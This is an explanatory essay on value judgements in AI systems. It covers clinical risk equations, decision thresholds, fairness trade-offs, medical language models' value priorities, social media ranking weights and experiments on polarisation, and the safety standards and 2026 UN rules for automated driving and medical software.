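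A lower estimate of kidney function can bring a Black patient's transplant forward, but it can also harm Black patients who need chemotherapy, because doctors reduce or withhold some cancer drugs when the kidneys are weak. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes simulations based on 340 Black trial patients, in which taking race out of an older equation increased the number who would be refused a drug or have their dose adjusted. The increase ranged from 61% to 163%, depending on the drug.

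Better measurement would remove part of the problem. In an English cohort, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* found two race-free creatinine equations less accurate in Black people than in white people, but found no evidence of such a difference for equations that used cystatin C, another substance in the blood. An American meta-analysis, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, found that equations combining the two substances had the same average error in Black and other participants, 1.8 units, although the estimate for Black participants was much less certain.

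### Choosing the threshold

Once the software has estimated a probability, somebody has to decide how high it must be before the patient needs a further test. The answer depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Let B be the benefit of flagging a person who has the disease, and H the harm of flagging one who doesn't. If the probability of disease is p, flagging is worthwhile on average when:

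p × B > (1 − p) × H

At the decision threshold, pt, the expected benefit of acting equals the expected harm, so H/B = pt/(1 − pt), where H is the harm of a false alarm and B is the benefit of catching a case. A threshold of 2% gives 2/98, or 1/49, which means that missing one case is as bad as 49 false alarms. At 10%, missing one case is as bad as nine false alarms.

The same ratio can be used to score a test on n people. Each true positive (TP) counts as 1, and each false positive (FP) takes off H/B:

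net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt/(1 − pt)

Flagging nobody scores zero, so a test with a negative score does more harm than good.

Take two cancer tests, each used on the same 1,000 people. Test X finds 9 cancers and raises 100 false alarms. Test Y finds 7 cancers and raises 20. The table gives their net benefit per 1,000 people:

| Threshold | Missing one cancer is as bad as | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
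| 2% | 49 false alarms | 9 − 100/49 = 6.96 | 7 − 20/49 = 6.59 |
| 10% | 9 false alarms | 9 − 100/9 = −2.11 | 7 − 20/9 = 4.78 |

At a threshold of 2%, X is slightly better. At 10%, Y is better, and X does net harm. The ranking changes only because the two thresholds put different values on a missed cancer. X finds two more cancers than Y but also gives 80 more false alarms, so the preference switches when one missed cancer is as bad as 40 false alarms, which is a threshold of about 2.4%.

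A hospital's threshold for reporting a disease implies a judgement about how bad it is to miss the disease compared with raising a false alarm, even if nobody there has ever discussed that judgement. Similarly, Knox and colleagues' break-even success rates showed how lightly the designers of driving rewards had penalised a crash.

The formula simplifies real medicine by giving full credit for overdiagnosed tumours and treating all false alarms alike, whether they lead to a second scan or a biopsy. It also needs a value for pt. Decision curve analysis, which Yu and colleagues mention as an alternative to asking people for their values, instead plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. The exact threshold doesn't matter if one test is better at every threshold a reasonable person might choose. But the curves for X and Y cross within that range, so someone still has to choose a threshold.

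### Unequal errors between groups

A system can also make more mistakes for some groups than for others. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites models predicting intensive-care deaths, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks that performed worse for people of lower socioeconomic status. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on a quantitative method for routinely checking whether models in use will produce biased results. Checking for bias is difficult partly because two natural standards of fairness conflict.

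Imagine a disease that affects 20% of group A and 5% of group B, with 1,000 people in each. In both groups, a test finds 80% of the people who are ill and wrongly flags 10% of those who are healthy.

| | People with the disease | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flagged person is ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Group B | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |

The error rates are the same in both groups, but an alarm is much more reliable in group A. When the disease is more common in one group, a test that raises any false alarms can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable alarms across the groups.

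The argument for equal error rates is that nobody should face a greater risk of a missed cancer because of the group they belong to. Developers could equalise the rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but a threshold reflects how bad a missed case is judged to be, so they would be treating a missed cancer as worse in one group than in the other. They could also make the test less accurate for the group it serves better, but that would help nobody. The case for intervening is stronger when resources are scarce, as with donor kidneys or places in care-management programmes, because a resource given to a healthier patient is no longer available to a sicker one.

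The objection to separate thresholds assumes that the probability estimates are accurate for everyone. The care-management scores understated Black patients' needs, so a single cut-off already treated the two groups differently. It therefore makes sense to look for a faulty label, poor measurement or missing data before adjusting thresholds. In the knee study, for example, a network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the radiologists' grade did, compared with 4.9 times for networks trained on mixed samples of the same size.

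### Asking patients

Medical decision analysis, which dates from the 1950s, separates the probability of an outcome from its utility, a number for how good or bad it is for someone. Yu and colleagues describe several ways to measure utilities by asking people.

In the standard gamble, a person chooses between living for a certain number of years in poor health and taking a gamble. The gamble has probability p of living for the same number of years in normal health and probability 1 − p of dying. The interviewer varies p until the person has no preference. If this happens at p = 0.9, the state of poor health has a utility of 0.9, on a scale where death is 0 and normal health is 1.

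The time trade-off measures how many years of life a person would give up to be healthy. Someone who values eight years in good health as much as ten in poor health gives poor health a utility of 0.8.

These numbers can be turned into a threshold. Suppose a woman rates the harm of a missed cancer at 0.4 on this scale. If she rates the harm of a false alarm at 0.005, one missed cancer is as bad as 80 false alarms, and test X suits her better. If she dreads biopsies and rates a false alarm at 0.02, the ratio is only 20, and she should choose Y.

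People's answers depend on how the interviewer words the question, and interviewing every patient takes too long. Health systems therefore often rely on average utilities from population surveys. An average is reasonable for a screening programme, which has to set some threshold, but it may be wrong for the woman who dreads biopsies. Yu and colleagues note that this raises a question of individual autonomy.

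### Doctor, insurer or parent

Even for a single patient, the people involved may value the same outcome differently. Yu and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy whose height has stayed at the 10th percentile for his age. In a stimulation test, his growth hormone peaks at 8, below the American cut-off of 10 but above the cut-off of 7 used in many other countries. He has no known mutation or other cause for his short stature. A doctor might weigh the rare side effects of two years of daily injections against a small or non-existent gain in height. The boy might feel that even a chance of 2 cm is worth the treatment, and the insurer, which would have to pay, might disagree.

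The researchers gave GPT-4 the same medical facts about this case each time, but told it to act as the doctor, the insurance company or the parents. As the doctor, it recommended treatment, and as the insurer, it gave a scientifically grounded rationale for refusing it, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025).

This flexibility is helpful if the instructions reflect what the patient wants. But a hospital or insurer may write them, and a patient who reads only the resulting medical argument can't tell who did. The payer also has a lot of money at stake. Harvard Magazine quotes Isaac Kohane, a Harvard researcher who worked on the growth hormone study, as saying that a 3% fall in authorisation rates across the system could redirect billions of dollars.

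### Labels and tests for medical language models

In 2026, a group led by Kohane proposed in *NEJM AI* that clinical AI should come with a label disclosing its values, as the University of Minnesota announced in *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* The label, called "Values In the Model", would state, for example, whether a system tends towards aggressive treatment or watchful waiting, and whether its developer tuned it to recommend more procedures.

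*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* gives the example of a 60-year-old man with back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that charges for each service recommends an MRI scan, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physiotherapy. Both recommendations are medically defensible, so a doctor who checks only for errors would accept either.

The group wants to fill in the labels using a large library of cases in which values conflict, with answers from patients, clinicians, insurers and others for comparison. One case concerns a young woman with anorexia and heart complications who refuses food supplements. When asked whether to place a feeding tube against her will, 47% of clinicians prioritized her autonomy and 53% prioritized preventing harm. Fourteen language models were also divided. Because there is no agreed answer, the label can describe a system's tendencies but can't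 show whether they are right.

Researchers have started to collect this kind of data. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 50 dilemmas to 12 language models and 25 American physicians. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable options. The researchers marked whether each option promoted (+1), violated (−1) or was neutral (0) towards four values: autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They then estimated the weight, w, that each respondent gave to each value v:

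log-odds of choosing option 1 = Σ w_v × (mark for option 1 − mark for option 2)

Finally, they rescaled the four weights to add up to 100%. The physicians as a group gave autonomy 43.7%. Eight of the models were within the range of variation among individual physicians, but the other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6% to 13%.

The models were also much more consistent than the physicians. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option, yet most models nearly always gave the same answer when asked ten times. If doctors are split 55 to 45, a patient who consults two at random has about an even chance of hearing both views. A patient who asks the same model twice will usually get the same view both times, and every other patient who uses that model will get that view too.

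The exact weights are fairly uncertain. When other physicians marked the options again, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the marks. With the new marks, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. The finding about which models were furthest from the physicians was more stable. The dilemmas also excluded compromise and further discussion, which doctors often use to resolve such conflicts.

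An earlier benchmark, *PrinciplismQA* (2025), seems to point the other way. It found that most models did best on autonomy and justice and struggled with beneficence, although medical fine-tuning helped. The models and methods differ, so the findings don't directly contradict each other. A model can also discuss a value well and then recommend the option that violates it. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, the models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, even when their final choices were one-sided.

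Values also vary between countries. In *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics*, Jin, Ying and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 260 Chinese medical, ethical and legal sources. Their aligned model outperformed larger ones on core ethical tasks, and they suggest that other countries could substitute their own sources. A model aligned this way would follow local norms, but not necessarily an individual patient's wishes.

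*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether stating a patient's wishes changes what a model recommends. Basu gave four models a cancer case and a cardiology case, adding statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. The models rated the aggressiveness of their own recommendations from 1 to 5. Every response acknowledged the patient's values, but the ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 and two other models averaged 2.0, so the choice of model could matter more than what the patient said.

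This is a pilot study, and nobody has checked the models' ratings against doctors' judgements. A small shift may also be correct when the evidence strongly favours one treatment. Still, a model's acknowledgement of a patient's wishes is poor evidence that they affected its advice. Basu also tried six changes to the instructions for GPT-5.2. Making it list the patient's values first slightly reduced their effect on its recommendation, while making it score each treatment against them slightly increased it. None of the improvements was statistically significant.

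## What does a recommender optimise, and is it what people want?

A recommender such as the one behind X's feed typically predicts the probability of each reaction to a post, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results to score the post. The company that runs the platform chooses the weights, and so decides which reactions should give a post more reach. If the predictions are accurate and people still dislike what they see, either the weights reward the wrong behaviour or behaviour is a poor guide to what people want.

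### What the weights decide

Suppose someone has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 4% and 5%.

| | Post A | Post B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply counts as much as a like | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 | A |
| A reply counts ten times as much | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54 | B |

The order switches when a reply counts 1.5 times as much as a like. The forecasts are the same in both rows, so better forecasts can't determine whether the order should switch. The ratio is a value judgement, much like a hospital's decision threshold.

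X gives a reply ten times the weight of a like. The company published its weights in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. The reply weight rises to 20 for original posts when the user and the poster follow each other.

The weight for reporting a post is −234, so a 0.1% chance of a report cancels out a 47% chance of a like. The large penalty may partly reflect a harsh judgement of offensive posts, but according to the code, rare actions also need large weights to affect the score at all. Each weight therefore mixes a judgement about value with a correction for frequency, and outsiders can't easily separate the two.

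Facebook's changes to its ranking weights are well documented. From 2017 it counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes (Merril and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*). The company took these reactions as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021). In January 2018 its head of News Feed announced that ranking would also favour posts that start conversations (Mosseri, *Bringing People Closer Together*). According to an internal note described in a CNN story on KVIA, a like counted for 1 point, a reaction for 5 and a "significant" comment for 30. A comment could qualify by its length alone, whether it was kind or abusive.

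Facebook reportedly counted an angry reaction as five likes, and staff warned that this could promote controversial posts. By 2019 the company's own data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook had cut the weight of an angry reaction to four likes in 2018 and later cut it to zero, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. People presumably meant much the same by the angry face throughout, but the company changed its view of how much it should count.

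X also adds 0.004 to a post's score for each second it expects someone to spend looking at the post, so about two minutes count as much as a like predicted with certainty. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* had warned against using such passive signals because they promote "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking".

### Why behaviour can misreport wants

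Ranking by engagement assumes that people's choices reveal their preferences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host refilling a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

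In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective side still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive side, in which case the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Let v be the average value of an item that the reflective side wants, and W the value of spending the same time elsewhere. An average visit then has 1/(1 − q) wanted items followed by p/(1 − p) unwanted ones, and its net benefit is:

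(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

With q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, the results are:

| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Average visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 items | 5 |
| 50% | 11 items | 4 |
| 80% | 14 items | 1 |
| 90% | 19 items | −4 |

As p rises from 0% to 80%, visits get 40% longer while the user loses four-fifths of the benefit. At 90%, the user's reflective side expects a loss, so the user stays away. The model can explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

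Longer visits can also mean that users benefit more. If the posts hold the reflective side's interest for 14 items without hooking anyone, the benefit is 7 instead of 1, but the platform records 14 items in both cases. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the platform's only goal is its users' welfare, so the mistake doesn't depend on advertising revenue, although advertising gives a company less reason to look for it.

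The model treats the reflective side's preferences as the real ones, which is open to question. Someone may say they want documentaries because it sounds good, but actually enjoy the comedies. Stated preferences are therefore also an imperfect proxy for what people want.

The model also keeps tastes fixed. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, studies recommenders that change them. A system trained for long-run engagement has an incentive to move users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Suppose a woman values gardening posts at 6 and political arguments at 4. After a year of mostly political arguments, she values gardening at 3 and arguments at 7. The feed now suits her, though it has become worse by the tastes she started with. Carroll and colleagues propose penalising shifts beyond a range that designers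 must first judge to be safe.

### Feeds and stated preferences

One way to check a feed is to ask people about the posts in it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

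The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of the ratings. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD), and they made readers feel worse about that side (0.17 SD). Readers wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but wanted its political tweets less (0.18 SD). Engagement was therefore a passable proxy for what readers wanted with most tweets, but a bad one with political tweets.

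Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by whether the person had said they wanted to see more like them. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Giving people what they ask for may therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided. But there were only about 20 tweets per person to re-rank, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from.

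Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a broader measure in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveying 715 X users on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and comparing the answers with the users' feeds. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) attributes this partly to people reacting to what offends them.

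### Effects on political attitudes

People can dislike a feed without being changed by it. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes detectably affected polarisation or other political attitudes. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) call these null results robust.

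They may still understate what ranking does, because participants had already used the ranked feed for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching the ranked feed on as well as off. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 American X users to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions to the right. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party's supporters compared with warmth towards one's own.

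The asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm led people to follow new accounts. About 11.7% of those who switched it on followed conservative accounts afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those follows remain when the algorithm is turned off, so its old recommendations keep shaping the chronological feed. This explanation fits the Meta results and resembles the preference shift that worried Carroll and colleagues. It doesn't show whether users were manipulated or simply found commentators they liked.

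Only about 1,200 participants started with the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure. The effect also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, so it may reflect X in 2023 more than the effects of ranking in general.

Two other experiments targeted specific kinds of content instead of switching the whole algorithm. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of them made up about a tenth of the average feed.

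After a week in which the extension moved these posts down, participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. A separate group that saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both results only just reached statistical significance. The effects were similar in size even though one group saw 91% less of this content and the other only 23% more, so the effect doesn't appear to scale simply with exposure. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards. There was no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts.

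In the larger and much longer Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 adults to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment lasted up to six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and a second also demoted insults and outrage. A third favoured political posts that challenged stereotypes of each party, a fourth favoured posts that both parties' supporters would value, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

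Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by only about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues point out that this reverses about two and a half years of the American trend towards greater polarisation. They found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

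Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, so a single result significant at the 5% level could be due to chance. But all five estimates were in the same direction, and the effect was similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effect was probably smaller than it would have been if the platform itself had made the change.

Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise on X matters for the commercial argument because it suggests that a less divisive feed does not always reduce the time users spend on a platform. However, users reported slightly worse experiences overall (0.038 SD).

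Together, the experiments suggest that ranking can change political attitudes, but only slightly within months. None could measure what happens when every user gets the new ranking and the people who write posts adapt to it.

### Remedies and paternalism

Changing a feed to improve people's lives or their politics can be criticised as paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. The existing feed isn't neutral either, since somebody chose its weights, and even a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. But this doesn't justify every alternative, because it still matters who chooses the new aim and whether users know about it.

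The mildest remedy is to survey users. A platform asks some of them whether they want to see more posts like a given one, trains a model to predict the answer for every post, and adds that prediction to the score. Suppose 60% of people similar to our user would say yes to post A and 20% would say yes to post B. If the prediction has a weight of 1, post A's score rises from 0.20 to 0.80 and post B's from 0.54 to 0.74, so A ranks first again.

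This is hard to call paternalistic, because the new signal comes from users themselves. But somebody still has to decide how much a user's stated preference counts against a click, and Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely have data on stated preferences. When they re-ranked feeds, they also found that respecting stated preferences can satisfy the individual while making political division worse, which Korinek and Balwit would call a failure of social alignment. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts without hostility to the other side, the feeds contained much less hostility and had no extra tilt towards the reader's own side.

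Bridging ranks posts by their approval across divides, and it is designed with a social aim. In a simple version, a post's score is the lower of its approval rates in two groups. A post liked by 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans scores 10, while one liked by 50% and 45% scores 45, although the first has the higher average. This resembles a car that protects the person at greatest risk instead of minimising total risk.

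The objection to bridging is more about political steering than paternalism. Bridging can push an accurate report down the feed because the report embarrasses one party, and it gives no weight to the views of people outside the two groups. Field evidence for this form of bridging is also weak. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, ranking for posts that both parties would value had no significant effect on polarisation by itself, and it reduced time spent on X.

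The third remedy uses a language model to score posts against chosen values. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) tested the idea on fixed feeds, comparing ranking anti-democratic posts lower with adding warnings or removing them. Piccardi and colleagues report that the approach reduced polarisation on fixed feeds, and they then tested it on live ones. Co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University that concerns about censorship led them not to remove any posts. Moving a post far down the feed is milder than deleting it, but the effect is the same for anyone who stops scrolling before reaching it.

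Whether changing a feed to reflect certain values is paternalistic depends largely on who chooses the values. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people reorder their own feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Using it to see less outrage is not paternalistic, because the user chooses the change. Epstein and colleagues built a similar extension, although Epstein warns that it could produce feeds that merely echo people's tastes.

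The charge is much stronger when a platform chooses the values for everyone. About three-quarters of Piccardi's participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience. They had agreed to join a study, but a platform could shift its users' political feelings without asking them and without most of them noticing. Telling users about the ranking and letting them turn it off would partly answer this objection, but not the worry that most people keep the default.

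In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044 SD but made people's reported experience worse by 0.068 SD. Promoting constructive posts while demoting insults and outrage reduced polarisation by almost as much, 0.042 SD, without a significant decline in experience. The second change is easier to defend because users give up less for a benefit that goes largely to society.

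### Young users

The most serious worries about harm concern teenagers, but these experiments provide very little evidence about them. Milli, Piccardi, Stray and their respective colleagues recruited only adults, and the participants in the study by Gauthier and colleagues were about 50 on average.

The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory cited research in which adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media had about twice the risk of poor mental health, including symptoms of depression and anxiety. Researchers disagree about how much of this extra risk social media causes, since unhappy teenagers may also use their phones more. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being among more than 350,000 adolescents. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did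 not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, but accepted that it can harm some of them.

A small average effect can include serious harm to a minority. If a feed made one teenager in 50 worse off by one standard deviation (SD) and left the others unchanged, the average would fall by only 0.02 SD. That is smaller than the polarisation effect that Stray and colleagues barely detected with more than 9,000 people.

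Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found in 2022 that Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 had a causal effect on students' mental health, making it worse, probably because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. Facebook did not yet rank posts by predicted engagement, so this is evidence about social media, not about recommenders. If comparison with classmates causes the harm, better ranking weights may not do much to prevent it.

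Researchers would have to give teenagers different rankings on their phones and follow them for months to find out how much the ranking itself contributes to the harm. Platforms could run such a trial, with consent from the teenagers and their parents, but independent researchers rely on browser extensions, which don't work in mobile apps. Courts and legislators therefore have to judge the harm without the most relevant evidence.

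## Which safety standards and laws apply to driving and diagnosis?

Cars and medical devices injured people long before they contained AI, so both industries already had detailed safety rules. In both, engineers list the hazards, estimate the risk of each, add controls to reduce it, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish the technical standards. Companies can choose whether to follow them unless a law or contract requires it. Regulators decide how much of the engineers' work to check before a product goes on sale.

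### Hazards on the road

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, covers hazards that arise when those electronics malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (0 to 3), exposure (0 to 4) and controllability (0 to 3). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. A higher controllability rating means that drivers are less able to prevent the harm, and a rating of 3 means that they would often be unable to.

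The standard uses a table to convert these ratings into a safety level, but adding the ratings gives the same answer as long as none is zero. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality control.

Suppose a fault can make a car drift out of its lane on a motorway. The crash could kill someone, so severity is 3, and cars spend much of their time on such roads, so exposure is 4. If at least 99% of drivers could steer back in time, controllability is 1, the total is 8 and the hazard is at level B. In a driverless taxi nobody can steer back, so controllability is 3, the total is 10 and the same fault is at level D. The target for dangerous random hardware failures is then ten times stricter, at fewer than one per 100 million hours. Software doesn't wear out, so for software a higher level means more rigorous design,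 review and testing.

Many of the worst hazards in automated driving involve no malfunction. A camera can work as designed and still miss a white lorry against a bright sky. ISO 21448 covers these cases and foreseeable misuse, such as a passenger falling asleep when the car may need them to take over. It divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers try to make the known hazards safe and to discover the unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. They can never show they have found them all, so the company has to set a limit for the remaining risk and give evidence that the car is below it.

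UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers the whole case for letting an autonomous vehicle operate. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises the scope of UL 4600 as safety cases, transparent behaviour and assurance of the whole system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, it might claim that the car yields to pedestrians at crossings, explain how the car detects them and what happens if a sensor fails, and include test results as evidence. UL 4600 lists many topics that the argument must cover but sets no maximum crash rate, so even a complete safety case depends on somebody's judgement of what is safe enough.

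### Hazards in the clinic

Under ISO 14971, medical device manufacturers use the same process to assess both faults and wrong answers given by working software. They estimate the severity and probability of each possible harm. They can split the probability into the chance that a dangerous situation arises and the chance that it then causes harm.

Suppose the software misses a cancer in 1 of every 1,000 women screened, and 1 in 5 misses leads to serious harm. The risk of serious harm is then 1 in 5,000. If a radiologist also reads every image and catches half of the misses, the risk falls to 1 in 10,000. The radiologist has the same role as the driver in a controllability rating. As with the driver, the estimate is fragile, because a radiologist who trusts the software may catch fewer misses than one who reads alone.

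| Step | Driving (ISO 26262) | Diagnosis (ISO 14971) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A malfunction, such as unintended steering | Any source of harm, including a wrong result from working software |
| Risk estimate | Severity, exposure and controllability | Severity and probability of harm |
| Control | Stricter engineering at higher levels | Safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings and training |
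| Residual risk | Must not be unreasonable | Must meet the manufacturer's criteria, or the benefit must outweigh it |

A companion standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC 62304, sets out how to develop and maintain medical software. Under the version amended in 2015, developers assume the software will fail and classify it by the harm that could result. Software is in class C if the failure could contribute to death or serious injury, class B if the injury would be less serious, and class A if no unacceptable risk would follow. Safeguards outside the software, such as an independent reading by a radiologist, can lower the class.

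This process is good at preventing bugs, but a bug-free model can still give the wrong answer for one patient in ten because it was trained on faulty labels or on data from patients unlike those it is now used on. Good software engineering won't fix that, so manufacturers also need clinical evidence.

### When benefit can justify risk

The main difference between the two regimes is in the last row of the table. If a medical device's residual risk is above the manufacturer's limit and no practicable measure would lower it, ISO 14971 allows the manufacturer to show that the medical benefit outweighs the risk. EU law requires manufacturers to weigh benefit against risk for every medical device.

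Suppose software finds a cancer that no other test finds early. Among 10,000 patients, it saves 100 lives but leads to 20 serious complications from biopsies on healthy people. The manufacturer had set a limit of five such complications. Raising the decision threshold would prevent some of them, but the software would then miss some cancers. The manufacturer can still argue for releasing the software, provided the evidence supports the benefit and the manufacturer tells users about the significant risks that remain.

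A driverless ambulance might reach hospital sooner than a careful human driver would, saving 100 patients but injuring 20 cyclists whom that driver would have avoided. ISO 26262 has no step for weighing the patients saved against the cyclists injured. The ambulance would also fail the new UN rules on driving systems, which require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

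The difference makes sense because of who takes the risk. The software finds cancer in some patients while others suffer complications, but nobody knows beforehand who will be in which group. Each patient accepts a small risk for a larger chance of benefit, and can refuse. The cyclists are exposed to risk without their consent and without that chance of benefit.

Benefits count indirectly in the rules for cars. ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable by society's moral standards, and society accepts a good deal of danger in exchange for mobility. Safety engineers also use the term "positive risk balance", which means that automated cars should cause less harm overall than the human drivers they replace. This compares injuries only with other injuries, so a company can't use it to justify extra crashes by pointing to shorter journeys or cheaper taxis.

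### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. They come in two versions with the same technical requirements. Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. These places recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether and how to put it into its own law (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

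The template passed after twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for it and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The source is the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of an online catalogue of UN vehicle documents.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter estimate of roughly a month for the new framework to take effect.

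Both versions cover systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including those that need a person ready to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the forum relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reports from road use than on fixed pass/fail tests.

The safety management system is how the company organises itself to keep the car safe throughout its life, including how it assesses risks and supervises suppliers, and authorities audit it. The safety case covers a particular driving feature and must contain claims, arguments and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. An authority reviews it and may run its own tests. Simulators must also meet credibility standards. The January 2026 draft even covered the qualifications of the staff who work on them, which the Alliance for Automotive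 Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade group, considers excessive.

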